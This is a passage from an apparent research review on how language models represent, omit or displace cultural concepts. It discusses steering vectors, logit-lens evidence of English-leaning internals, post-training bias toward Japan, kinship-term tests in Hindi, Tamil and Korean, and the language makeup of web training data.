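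But the model may not have connected lemongrass with Thailand on its own. In the invented example, the vector increases mentions of lemongrass because someone supplied sentences about Thailand that mention it. A model that knew about lemongrass but had never linked it to Thailand would respond the same way. The probe has a similar weakness, since it learns from labeled sentences which activations go with which country. GPT-4.1 wrote about half the sentences, so some of the knowledge about what is distinctively Thai came from a different, stronger model. Veselovsky and colleagues' vectors avoid this problem because they come only from the model's own response to a country's name.

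The comparison with prompting also favored steering. For each country, Khanuja and colleagues chose the smallest α at which the steered text scored higher on culture than the explicitly prompted text and remained fluent. They don't mention using separate prompts to choose α, so steering's wins on faithfulness are partly a result of the selection. They didn't tune the prompt in this way. "I am from Thailand" includes no request for Thai content, and someone who says it before asking for a description of a sunset may not want any. A fairer comparison would use a prompt with a request for little-known details of Thai life.

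The judges are a more serious concern. For a review of an imaginary gadget, the prompt naming India produced a tea maker, and steering alone produced a "Spiritual Plasma Cooker" with an aroma of turmeric. Both scored 7 out of 10 for faithfulness. Combining steering with the prompt produced a divine flute "from the house of Lord Krishna", which received the highest score, 8. For the kite story, the prompt naming Egypt produced a boy called Youssef and scored 5. The combined method produced a narrator called Ka-Ra, whose kite was decorated with hieroglyphs and the god Horus, and scored 6. The judges had instructions to reward nuanced and accurate portrayals, but many Egyptians would probably find Youssef more faithful.

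Other evidence suggests that models are poor judges of cultural accuracy. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) had a native-speaking linguist and Gemini 2.0 Flash grade the same 1,238 answers about the Igbo people of Nigeria. The two agreed closely on the quality of the language but hardly at all on whether the cultural content was right, which Gemini graded far too leniently. The study had only one human grader, so some of the disagreement could reflect that person's judgment.

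### Groups outside the 22 countries

Of the 22 countries, Egypt is the only one in Africa and Mexico the only one in Latin America, while England, Scotland and the United Kingdom each have a separate entry. This is because each country needed 500 statements to be included, which selects the countries that English-language websites discuss most. CANDLE's filter also removes personal experience. It keeps "Germans like their currywurst" but rejects a sentence about someone's own trip to Germany, so it would have rejected the kind of testimony that members of Carmita Wood's group exchanged. Because each country has a single prototype, the method averages over everyone in India and has no prototype for a group that lives in many countries, such as autistic people.

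Khanuja and colleagues acknowledge that countries are a crude proxy for cultures, and point out that their method works with any group for which there is data. About 200 sentences per country were enough, and a community could write that many in a few days. But the published results provide the least evidence about the groups for whom the question of missing concepts is most pressing.

The models were also small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models would probably do better, since they store more facts and had smaller gaps in Veselovsky and colleagues' tests.

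Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, tried steering on models of up to 72 billion parameters and covered Hausa speakers in Nigeria and Amharic speakers in Ethiopia. They used questions about everyday life with answers that people had supplied, so no model had to judge faithfulness. Steering improved accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points for any one place and lowered it for others. This result is much weaker, but their vectors represented languages rather than cultures, and some were poor matches. For Algerian Arabic, they used a vector from Kabyle, a Berber language. The questions also tended to name the country, which left less for steering to draw out.

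The Igbo study is a harder test of the whole view because its questions were very explicit. One asked how an Igbo family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. The models did very well when choosing from four answers and very badly when explaining the answer themselves. On the same questions, GPT-4o mini chose correctly 87.0 percent of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3 percent of the time. For most of the eight models, the explanations were no more accurate in English than in Igbo. Uzor and colleagues conclude that the models "have not learned Igbo culture in any language".

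That conclusion is slightly too strong. A model that recognizes an answer it can't produce may have stored the fact but failed to recall it, as Calderon and colleagues found with their reversed questions. Pardasani and Singh saw a similar difference with kinship terms. However, the wrong options may simply have been easy to rule out. One wrong option described a proverb about sharing first with the extended family as a call for "absolute egalitarianism", and Llama 3.3 70B scored 99.0 percent on the English questions.

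Gemini 2.0 Flash is an exception. It averaged 0.24 out of 2 for cultural accuracy when the questions and instructions were in English, and 0.78 when both were in Igbo. So it had learned things about Igbo culture that English questions did not draw out, the reverse of the pumpkin case. *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a test in 15 African languages, raises the opposite possibility, that models know some cultural facts in English but cannot retrieve them when asked in the local language. Testing in only one language could therefore make it look as if a model lacks knowledge it has. Even in its best condition, though, Gemini averaged well under half the maximum score.

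More explicit questions also expose gaps in models' knowledge that vague questions hide. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) tested models on Korean users' questions about pictures. After the researchers rewrote the questions to be more explicit, missing cultural knowledge accounted for 19.0 percent of the remaining errors, up from 12.7 percent. For example, models identified orange bags beside a rural road as road safety markers or wasp traps, but Korean drivers would know that the bags hold sand for snowy weather.

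Models perform worst on the least documented groups. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) tested 28 models and found that average accuracy fell from 37.0 percent for languages with a lot of web text to 12.7 percent for those with the least. In Lumasaba, a Ugandan language, no model got more than 22 percent of the riddles right. Scores like these could result from either a lack of knowledge or a failure to recall it.

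A technique from *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) could help show whether a model lacks an answer or has learned it but fails to produce it. It gives the model only the first token of the right answer, checks whether the model can finish it, and compares the result with what happens after equally plausible wrong beginnings. If a model could finish an Igbo or Lumasaba answer from its first token, it would very probably have learned the answer already. If even several tokens did not help, new training text would be the more promising remedy.

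## The case that dominant concepts displace the right ones

A model that has learned the right concept may still use a more dominant one instead. Falbo (2022) describes the human version of this problem in *Hermeneutical Injustice*. She argues that hermeneutical injustice can come from having too many concepts, when a distorting one crowds out an accurate one that everybody already has. Fricker, Pohlhaus and Dotson all assume that it involves a gap in shared concepts.

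### The golden boy

Her main example is Brock Turner, a student athlete at Stanford who sexually assaulted an unconscious woman, Chanel Miller. Miller knew what he had done to her, and everyone understood her accusation. But many people would not apply the concept "rapist" to Turner because he fitted the concept "golden boy", a privileged and athletic young man who could do no wrong. His father's letter to the judge was mostly about sports and schoolwork. A childhood friend wrote that Turner was "not a monster". The judge sentenced him to six months in jail, and he served three.

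Falbo borrows the philosopher Kate Manne's account of the reasoning behind such letters: golden boys are not rapists, this man is a golden boy, so he is not a rapist. The argument is valid, but its first premise is false. Someone who believes that premise can still use the concept of a rapist competently in other cases. Falbo compares such a person to someone who knows what fruit is but doesn't realize that an avocado is one, because people associate fruit with sweetness and avocados with savory cooking.

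She calls this positive hermeneutical injustice because it comes from a distorting concept, whereas Carmita Wood's case is negative because a concept was missing. Fricker had noticed that stereotypes can do this kind of damage. Her 2007 book discusses Edmund White's novel about a gay youth in the 1950s who struggles against the idea that homosexuality is a sickness. But she defined the injustice in terms of missing concepts, and by that definition Miller did not suffer it.

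A defender of Fricker could reply that there was a gap after all, because people who think rapists are monsters may lack an adequate concept of a rapist. Falbo's avocado example is meant to block this reply, since hardly anyone would have any concepts if having one required applying it correctly every time. That seems right for a single odd case like the avocado, but it is less clear for someone who would excuse every well-connected defendant.

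### From hearers to models

Applied to a language model, this argument depends on how strongly the training text connects a particular description with each concept. How common each concept is overall doesn't quite explain the displacement, since "golden boy" can displace "rapist" even though it is surely the rarer phrase in print. If most stories about a charming professor and a secretary are romances, a model may describe such a pair in romantic terms, however often the phrase "sexual harassment" appears elsewhere.

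The way a model picks words can make a modest imbalance in its training text worse. Suppose that 60 percent of the training text about some conduct calls it flirting and 40 percent calls it harassment, and that the model learns these proportions exactly. Its answers will keep the same balance if it picks words at random according to their probabilities, but it will choose "flirting" every time if it always picks the most probable word.

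The idea becomes trivial, though, if it means only that other words were more probable, since that is true whenever a model leaves out the right concept. To be worth stating, the claim has to be that one particular competing concept repeatedly displaces the right one, and that the model would have used the right one if the competing concept had been weaker. Researchers have proposed two mechanisms that might produce such a competing concept, one in pretraining and one in post-training.

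### English in the middle layers

A model pretrained mostly on English handles other languages through something close to English. The main evidence comes from the logit lens, a technique introduced in 2020 by a blogger known as nostalgebraist.

After the last layer, a model multiplies its activations **h** by a large table of learned numbers, the unembedding matrix *U*. This gives each token *t* a score, or logit, *z*ₜ. The model then turns the scores into probabilities:

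**z** = *U***h**, P(*t*) = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z*ₖ)

The sum runs over every token *k* in the vocabulary. The list of activations has the same length at every layer, so researchers can apply this last step to the activations from a middle layer. The result is the word the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (*Do Llamas Work in English?*, 2024) used the lens on Llama 2, a family of models from Meta whose training text was about 90 percent English. One task was to translate the French word *fleur* into Chinese. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, the lens showed no clear answer for roughly the first 40. English was the most probable language for the next 30, with words such as "flower", and the correct Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten.

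Wendler and colleagues thought the model works with abstract concepts that are "biased toward English", so the English word is the one closest to the concept. They did not think it translates everything into English and back, because most of the content of the middle activations had no bearing on which token came next.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) extended this to whole sentences. They had four models write in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in an earlier layer. In Mandarin it did for 71 percent of words in Gemma 2 27B, but for only 41 percent in Aya 23 35B, a model trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often passed through English, but in the two least English-centered models, words like "the" and "and" mostly did not. Schut and colleagues also found that steering vectors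 made from English sentences generally changed the topic of a non-English sentence more reliably than those made from the sentence's own language. This is better evidence than the lens alone because the researchers changed the output as well as observing the activations.

Some of what models write is consistent with this claim. In *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models often gave answers from English-speaking culture when asked in other languages about subjects from holidays to values. GPT-4o did something similar when it described pumpkins as orange in Japanese.

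### How much the lens can establish

Other methods give a more neutral picture. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced the intermediate steps that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to turn a prompt into an answer. Willison (2025) notes that the model used similar steps for the same prompt in three languages. Shared steps could still lean toward English, but *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that they also develop in models trained without English or any other dominant language. Sharing therefore does not depend on English, although the shared concepts may lean toward English when it makes up most of the training text.

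The logit lens may also exaggerate how much English models use internally. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same activations in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One method ignored the output vocabulary and compared each set of activations with those typical of each language. It detected much less English than the logit lens did, especially in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. Bayazit and colleagues do not say which method is right, since nobody can observe a model's internal language directly. But the lens can only show tokens the model is close to producing, and in a model trained mostly on English, those will tend to be English.

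Some tendency toward English still appears in a causal test. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) combined the lens with patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and watch the effect on the output. Both methods pointed to a default toward English and other well-resourced languages written in the Latin alphabet. In runs from English to Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, the probability of English function words rose from 1 percent at layer 16 to 47 percent at layer 22, then fell to 3 percent by layer 33. Some of this is unsurprising because English was the starting language.

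The strength of the lean also depends on training. Bayazit and colleagues found it weaker in Aya 23 than in Llama 2, and weaker still in Apertus, a more multilingual model. *OpenSeal* (2026) found a stronger lean in a model trained only on translated text than in one trained on a broader multilingual mix.

None of this establishes that English concepts displace others. Wendler and colleagues chose words with a one-token English translation, so their experiment had no concept that English could distort. Bayazit and colleagues' controlled tests also used concepts with a word in every language tested. A useful experiment would take a word like the Akan *ntoro*, which needs a phrase in English, and check whether the middle layers represent it as plain "inheritance" and whether that shows in the answer. No 2026 study seems to have done this. The lens would be a poor tool for this experiment because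 it shows one token at a time and could miss a concept that English expresses only in a phrase. Jung and colleagues' result also gives some reason to doubt displacement, because Korean emotion words without an English equivalent stayed relatively far from their English neighbors, though the models were trained on plenty of Korean.

A model's opinions vary with the language of the prompt more than they should if everything passed through one set of English-like concepts. In *Clash of Languages*, Wang (2026) had 11 models write roughly 74,000 passages on 14 social and political topics in 16 languages. Prompt language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in what counted as a neutral position as the choice of model did. Whatever happens in the middle layers, much of what models associate with each language reaches the output.

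### Why so many answers are about Japan

The evidence that post-training narrows answers is more direct. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) compiled 1,320 short questions that don't name a place, such as what traditional dances exist "in region/place". Each prompt told the model to choose the place. They put the questions to eight models in 24 languages and had another model list the countries in each answer. The eight included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, all now more than a year old.

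About two thirds of the answers were about a country where the language of the question is official. In the rest, the models mentioned Japan 13,261 times, the United States 9,518 times, and India and China fewer than 4,000 times each. Five models mentioned Japan most often, two mentioned the United States most often, and Gemini mentioned both equally often. Even in English, Japan came up more often than the United States, with 2,893 mentions to 2,028. Japan was less prominent on politics and history.

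The amount of text in a country's language does not explain this. German makes up 6.0 percent of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and Japanese 5.2 percent, yet the models mentioned Germany only about 2,100 times in languages other than German. Perhaps people who write about culture in general often use Japan as an example, so a question about "culture" prompts the models to mention Japan, much as a swimming scholarship brings a golden boy to mind.

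To find out when the preference develops, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight other models before and after post-training, using only the English questions. They gave the untrained-for-chat versions, known as base models, a few sample questions and answers to imitate. These are the averages per model:

| | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with no usable answer | 243 | 13 |
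| Mentions of Japan | 148 | 341 |
| Mentions of the United States | 299 | 343 |
| Mentions of India | 146 | 92 |
| Mentions of China | 70 | 97 |
| Mentions of France | 53 | 23 |
| Mentions of Russia | 26 | 3 |
| Different countries named | 116 | 149 |
| Evenness of mentions (normalized entropy) | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Normalized entropy is 1 if a model mentions every country equally often and 0 if it mentions only one. It fell in seven of the eight models and rose slightly in Gemma 2 9B. So the finished models named more countries in total, but a few countries made up a larger share of the mentions. The rise for China came entirely from the three Qwen models, which were developed by the Chinese company Alibaba.

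Fernandez de Landa and colleagues say that post-training pushed the models toward both Japan and the United States. But the base models failed to give a usable answer much more often than the post-trained ones, partly because answers that copied a country from the samples did not count. Per 100 usable answers, mentions of Japan rose on average from about 14 to 26 after post-training, while mentions of the United States fell from 28 to 26.

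OLMo's developers publish versions of their models from several stages of training, which help show when the change happened. Most of it came with supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. In OLMo 3 7B, mentions of Japan rose from 35 to 395 at this stage and reached 478 in the finished model, although the base version had given no usable answer to 608 questions. In OLMo 2 7B, mentions of the United States rose most, from 97 to 520, while mentions of Japan rose from 64 to 130. The favored country therefore probably depends on the sample answers, which Fernandez de Landa and colleagues suggest examining next.

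Differences in prompting could explain some of the change, but Japan and the United States still stood out when Fernandez de Landa and colleagues gave three finished OLMo models the base models' prompt.

Post-training can apparently narrow what a model writes about without making its internal processing more English. Bayazit and colleagues expected instruction tuning to make activations in the middle layers lean more toward English, but they found only small differences.

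This is limited evidence of displacement. A question that names no place has no right answer, so a model that keeps choosing Japan is not leaving out a more accurate concept. The study also counts whole countries as local, so an answer about Delhi would be local for a question in Assamese, as would one about Madrid for a question in Basque. If national culture were displacing Assamese or Basque culture, these figures would not show it. The study does show that a fairly small amount of training on sample answers can make a model return to the same few subjects, as it would have to if dominant concepts were displacing others.

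### How to tell displacement from the alternatives

The displacement view traces the problem to whose text the model learned from, as does the view that concepts are missing. It also holds that the model has learned the right concept, which it shares with the view that concepts are present but not drawn out. It differs from both in the prediction it leads to about what happens when someone weakens the dominant concept.

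Suppose a model reads an account of what happened to Carmita Wood and has to name the professor's conduct. It gives "flirting" a probability of 60 percent, "harassment" 30 percent and everything else 10 percent. If a developer blocks "flirting" by setting its probability to zero and scaling up the rest, "harassment" rises to 30/40, or 75 percent. If the model had instead started with "harassment" at 1 percent and everything else at 39, blocking "flirting" would raise "harassment" only to 1/40, or 2.5 percent. In that case "flirting" was not the main obstacle, and the model either lacks the concept of harassment or needs a cue to bring it out.

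The same method applies to longer answers, but it would require blocking a whole family of words. For a dispute between an Akan father and son, one could block words about genes and personality and see whether the model uses *ntoro* instead. Blocking words gives the model no information about Akan ideas, unlike a prompt that asks for an Akan point of view.

Existing steering results do not settle whether dominant concepts displace the right ones. Khanuja and colleagues' vectors add what is distinctive of one country and subtract what is typical of the others, so the improvement could come from the addition or the subtraction. Using only the subtraction would test displacement directly.

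If dominant concepts displace the right ones, a model's wrong answers should cluster on the dominant concept, as when Google Translate produced "elder brother" in four languages. A model that simply lacked the right concept might give more varied answers, but it could also give the same common answer each time, so clustering is only weak evidence of displacement.

Changing irrelevant details would be more informative. Researchers could give a model the same account of the professor's conduct twice, once with nothing else about him and once with his prizes, his charm and his happy marriage. If the model labeled the conduct harassment in the first version and friction between colleagues in the second, it would clearly have the concept, but the flattering details would have stopped it from applying the concept. This would closely resemble what Falbo describes in the Turner case.

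The view would lose support if blocking the dominant concept left the right one as improbable as before, or if flattering details made no difference. The post-training version would also lose support if base models applied the right concept no more often than finished ones do. Nobody seems to have made that comparison. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues measured which countries come up, not whether a concept fits a case.

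## What counts as having a concept

All three answers depend on being able to tell whether a model has a concept. Mollema does not accept a correct definition as proof, while those who think models have the knowledge but are hard to draw it out of often accept a correct answer. Philosophers also disagree about what it takes for a person to have a concept, and their accounts require different evidence.

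### Representations, abilities and inferences

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), the default view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations. On this view, when Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy, her mind has separate representations of Dave, Cathy, and being taller. These representations are her concepts, and she can recombine them to think that Cathy is taller than Dave.

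In a language model, the counterpart of a concept would be a pattern of activations. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) gives two conditions for such a pattern to represent something. The pattern has to carry information about that thing, which researchers can check with a probe. The model also has to use the information, which they can check by changing the pattern and seeing whether the output changes to match. If a model had the concept of sexual harassment, some pattern would appear whenever it read about harassment, however the account was worded, and removing that pattern would stop the model from treating the conduct as harassment. Millière and Buckner add that a representation can be wrong, so a theory of representation also has to explain what the pattern is supposed to respond to.

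People can have a concept in this sense and still be badly mistaken about it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a concept from the information people use to apply it. Someone who thinks arthritis occurs in muscles may still have the concept of arthritis. By this standard, an official who thought sexual harassment was a kind of flirting could still have had the concept of sexual harassment. That would not have helped Carmita Wood, so the standard is too low for most of this report's purposes.

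Other philosophers think a concept is an ability. Having the concept of a cat might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Michael Dummett defended this view by arguing that a symbol in the mind explains nothing by itself, since we still have to ask what makes it a symbol for cats. This account is the easiest to apply to a language model because we can test its abilities without looking inside it.

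It is hard to decide how good the ability has to be to count as having a concept. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes the assumption that a machine either has a capability at a human level or doesn't have it at all. On that assumption, any significant difference between human and model scores would prove that the model lacked the capability. But people also apply concepts unevenly. For example, they recognize an apple as a fruit faster than a plum because apples are more typical. A fair test of a model would include less typical cases, such as a man whose younger female colleague harasses him, but would not treat a single mistake as decisive.

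On a third account, a concept gets its meaning from its role in inference, through its connections to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that models probably capture important parts of meaning in this way. They point out that "justice" is meaningful although it refers to no clear object in the world. People constantly connect such ideas in writing, so a model can learn the connections from text. This account fits Clanchy's explanation of why "he made me uncomfortable" would not have been enough for the official in Wood's case.

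A well-known problem is that if every inference involving a concept helps define it, two people who disagree about anything related to harassment have different concepts of it. Anyone who claims that a model lacks a group's concept therefore has to say which inferences matter. Millière and Buckner also think it is unclear whether statistical connections between words amount to real inferences or only simulate them.

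Some philosophers reject all of this for language models. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues for the claim in its title on the grounds that models lack the right kind of intentions, and that conceptual roles can't make up for this. If so, models lack the concept of rice as much as that of *ntoro*. But the paper accepts that people can gain knowledge from what models write, so a user might still learn much more about American fathers than about Akan ones. The question about marginalized groups would therefore remain, though in different words. There are also positions in between. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes five, which differ partly over whether training on feedback gives a chatbot a kind of meaning that a plain language model lacks.

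### Four tests

These accounts suggest four tests. For the Hindi word *nani*, a mother's mother, they would be:

1. Picking the term from a list. The model chooses *nani* when a question asks for the word for a mother's mother.
2. Producing the term unprompted. The model writes *nani* in a message to such a grandmother, although nobody has shown it the word.
3. Drawing the right inferences. From the fact that a woman is Ravi's *nani*, the model works out that her son is Ravi's *mama*, or mother's brother.
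4. Applying the concept to a new case. The model reads an unfamiliar story about a family and identifies the *nani*, although the story never uses the word.

The first two tests depend on knowing the word, so someone who had the concept but no word for it would fail both. The other two are closer to what the ability and inference accounts require. If concepts are representations, all four tests provide only indirect evidence.

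People who pass one test of a concept usually pass the others, which is why school exams can be short. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found that this doesn't hold for language models. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, the models misclassified about 28 percent of examples, compared with the half they would have gotten wrong by guessing. They also failed about 40 percent of the tasks that involved writing or editing an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. A Claude model correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then rejected its own answer.

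Mancoridis and colleagues report no human scores on these tasks, some of which required judgment, such as spotting psychological biases in Reddit posts. The models they tested are also old by now. Still, the result supports Mollema in not accepting a definition as proof that a model has a concept.

### Choosing a kinship term and writing one

Pardasani and Singh compared the first two tests directly, using 25 family relations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. Their English prompts asked for a short birthday greeting or wedding invitation to a relative, written in one of these languages. Five open-weight models answered every prompt three times, producing 4,500 messages. About half the prompts gave only a vague term such as "uncle", which could have several right answers, so the main results come from prompts that stated the exact relation, such as "father's elder brother".

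Two of the models also answered multiple-choice questions about the same relations, with four options each.

| Model | Chose the right term | Wrote the right term |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | not tested | 72.29% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | not tested | 48.70% |
| Sarvam-M | not tested | 40.48% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.67% | 36.00% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.92% | 24.24% |

GPT-OSS-120B left two multiple-choice questions blank, and both of its figures exclude those two items.

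Pardasani and Singh call the difference between the last two models' multiple-choice and message-writing results an "evaluation-format gap". They warn against concluding from it that the models have learned most of the terms and fail to recall them. The multiple-choice questions supplied the right word in the right script, and the model only had to return a letter. To write a message, it had to recall the word, spell it and fit it into a greeting.

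The wrong options were also fairly easy to rule out. One question asked for the Tamil word for a father's younger brother, and all three wrong options were words for women. (GPT-OSS-120B got it wrong anyway and chose the word for a husband's sister.) A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the terms and, for the rest, rules out two options and guesses between the other two:

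score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2 × score − 1

For GPT-OSS-120B, a score of 90.67 percent would then mean that it recognized roughly 81 percent of the terms, still more than twice the share it wrote correctly. Easy options alone are unlikely to explain the gap between the two shares.

Elimination and guessing might explain much of Llama-3.3-70B's gap between choosing the right term and writing it, outside Korean. The model chose the right term in all 27 Korean questions but wrote no Korean characters in its 162 Korean messages, which mostly mixed Korean in Latin letters with English. The scoring program accepted only native script, so all 162 failed. In Hindi and Tamil together, the model chose the right term 66 percent of the time and wrote it 37 percent of the time. By the formula above, a score of 66 percent would mean knowing only 32 percent of the terms, so elimination and guessing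 could account for the entire gap in these two languages.

The scoring program also searched each message only for an exact match with an accepted spelling and did not check how the word was used. It could therefore reject a correct term with an unlisted ending, or accept a message in which the right term appeared only in an explanation. Of the 1,020 messages that passed, 312 also contained another kinship term from the list. Pardasani and Singh did not have people check a sample of the results, so nobody knows how often the program was wrong.

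The program also required each message to contain the listed term, though a good message might not. Many Koreans address either grandmother as *halmeoni*, but the program accepted only *oe-halmeoni* for a mother's mother. The Hindi word for a wife's brother, *sala*, is also a common insult, so a tactful birthday greeting might well avoid it. This may be part of the reason relatives by marriage were among the hardest for the models.

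One result is hard to blame on the format. GPT-OSS-120B always wrote in the right script, but its Hindi was 90 percentage points more accurate for relatives through a father or brother than for the matching relatives through a mother or sister. A gap that large means it got at least 90% of the first kind right and at most 10% of the second. In greetings to a mother's mother, for example, it wrote *dadiji*, which means a father's mother. Yet it made only one mistake in the Hindi multiple-choice questions it answered. Since the model could recognize the maternal terms, it seems more likely that paternal terms displaced them in its writing than that it didn't know them.

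The pattern did not hold generally, though. The same difference was only 3.3 points for GLM-5.1 in Hindi, and it averaged 4.0 points across all five models in Korean. It averaged 9.2 points in Tamil, but four of the five Tamil pairs use the same word on both sides, so differences of that size may mean very little.

None of this shows that a model lacked the concept of a mother's mother. The prompt stated the relation in plain English and tested whether the model could find the Hindi, Tamil or Korean word for it.

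### Finding lexical gaps from embeddings

Two native speakers of each language checked the terms in the kinship test. For most other subjects, nobody has a list of words that lack an equivalent in another language. Jung and colleagues designed their comparison of Korean and English emotion adjectives to find such words from their embeddings, the numbers a model assigns to each word.

They put each adjective into the sentence "I am X", or its Korean equivalent, and measured its similarity to the nearest adjective in the other language with a score that corrects for words that are close to almost everything:

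CSLS(*x*, *y*) = 2 cos(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)

Here cos(*x*, *y*) is the similarity between the two words, and *r* is a word's average similarity to its ten nearest words in the other language. Suppose a Korean adjective has a similarity of 0.8 to its closest English one. If *r* is 0.6 for both words, the score is 2(0.8) − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the two words are unusually close. If *r* is 0.75 for both, the score is only 0.1, and the match is little better than several others.

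Jung and colleagues combined scores from several models and layers in a classifier that estimated how likely each word was to have no single-word translation. It correctly identified 18 of the 19 such words in Korean and 26 of the 27 in English. The English word it missed was "lovesick". The Korean word it missed has two meanings, "enraged" and "in one's glory", and only one lacks an English equivalent.

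The classifier also flagged many words that do have translations. Given one word with a translation and one without, it would rate the one without as more likely to be a gap 81 percent of the time in Korean and 76 percent in English. Only 19 Korean words lacked a translation, while 209 had one, so even a modest error rate produces many false alarms. The method can save bilingual experts time, but they still have to check its suggestions.

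Jung and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the information that distinguishes a Korean word from its English neighbors, so their study provides only part of the evidence about concepts that the representation account requires. To find out whether a word is distant only because it is rare, one could check whether it is close to the right Korean words. One could also describe several situations and ask the model which one would make a person feel what the word describes.

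### Telling a missing concept from a missing name

To find out whether a model has a concept it can't name, a researcher has to test the concept without using the name. Kinship suits this test because its terms often carry expectations about how relatives should behave. In many North Indian families, for example, a mother's brother brings gifts to his sister's household before her child's wedding. The researcher could describe a bride's family with one uncle on each side, leave out all the Hindi terms, and ask which uncle's failure to bring gifts would hurt the bride's mother more, and why. Using several invented families would make it harder for the model to succeed by repeating something it had memorized.

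A separate question would ask for the Hindi word for that uncle. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* describes a 2025 experiment of this kind, in which models read a description and predicted the matching term. This avoids most of the complications of writing a birthday message. The two questions have four possible outcomes:

| | Gives the word *mama* | Does not give it |
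|---|---|---|
| Judges the wedding cases correctly | Has the concept and the name | Has the concept but cannot produce the name |
| Judges them wrongly | Has the word without this part of the concept | May lack the concept, or may need help to apply it |

When a model fails both questions, the researcher could tell it that the uncle on the mother's side is the bride's *mama*, without explaining the word, and ask about the wedding again. Pardasani and Singh propose a similar future test in which the model is given the right term and has to use it in a message. If the model's judgments about the wedding improved, it had probably learned what people expect of a *mama* but needed to see the word to use that knowledge.

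Some prompts should use a made-up word instead, in case any label makes the model pay more attention to the difference between the uncles. If *mama* helped no more than the made-up word and stronger hints also failed, the model would probably lack the concept. The researcher must not define the word, because a model can learn a new concept from a definition in the prompt.

Researchers can only use cases to test for a concept that has no name in any language. People from the community would have to write those cases and decide which answers are right, since a researcher who had only read about the community might lack the concept too.

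## Whether scarce training text leaves a gap in concepts

A test may show that a model lacks a concept without showing why. The usual explanation is a shortage of training text. Much of that text comes from the web, so researchers can count how much there is in each language. It is harder to tell whether a concept that is rare in the text is missing from the model.

### The languages of the web

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008. It cites a Mozilla Foundation study of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023, which found that at least 64 percent were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's archive. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English".

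Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated the languages of the pages in its August 2026 crawl, leaving out pages with very little text. They classified 35.9 percent of the pages as English only, 25.0 percent as a mix of English and another language, and 37.3 percent as having no English. English therefore accounts for 36 percent of the pages, or 61 percent if the mixed pages count as English. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) puts English at nearly half of all web addresses, which is about the same as the crawl's share if each mixed page counts as half English. Another World Bank report says that 19 percent of the world's people speak English. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, add that English has a disproportionate share of the high-quality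 text used to train the leading models.

Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, compared how widely each of the 7,613 living languages is spoken with how much of it is online. Their vitality score combines the number of first-language speakers with a rating of whether children still learn the language. Their digital presence score combines web pages from a 2023 crawl, Wikipedia articles, datasets, models and language archives. About 2,000 languages, or 27 percent, were above the median for vitality but below it for digital presence. Khanna and Li call these languages "Invisible Giants". They contrast Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers and little digital content, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and a disproportionately large presence online.

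Khanna and Li exaggerate when they call these 2,000 languages "giants" with millions of speakers. A language only had to exceed the median to qualify, and most languages on the list are small, so many of the 2,000 must have far fewer speakers than that. Khanna and Li also write, without having tested any models, that models "cannot represent" the knowledge of communities whose languages are missing from the training text.

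Who wrote the text also matters. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched for state media articles in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections of filtered Common Crawl pages. They found that state media supplied 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages, 7.8 percent of the Belarusian and 7.0 percent of the Hausa, compared with 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025. Most of the Hausa articles came from editorially independent public broadcasters. Government-controlled outlets produced 58.5 percent of the Uyghur articles, but that category includes Radio Free Asia, which is funded by the United States, so we can't tell from this figure whose account of Uyghur life a model would learn. A model that learns a language largely from news bulletins will also have more practice with elections than with family conversation.

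### What filtering removes

Developers filter crawled web pages before training on them, and one of the first steps is to identify each page's language. Common Crawl uses a detector that recognizes 160 languages, about 2 percent of the number Khanna and Li studied. The detector mislabels pages in any other language or leaves them unlabeled.

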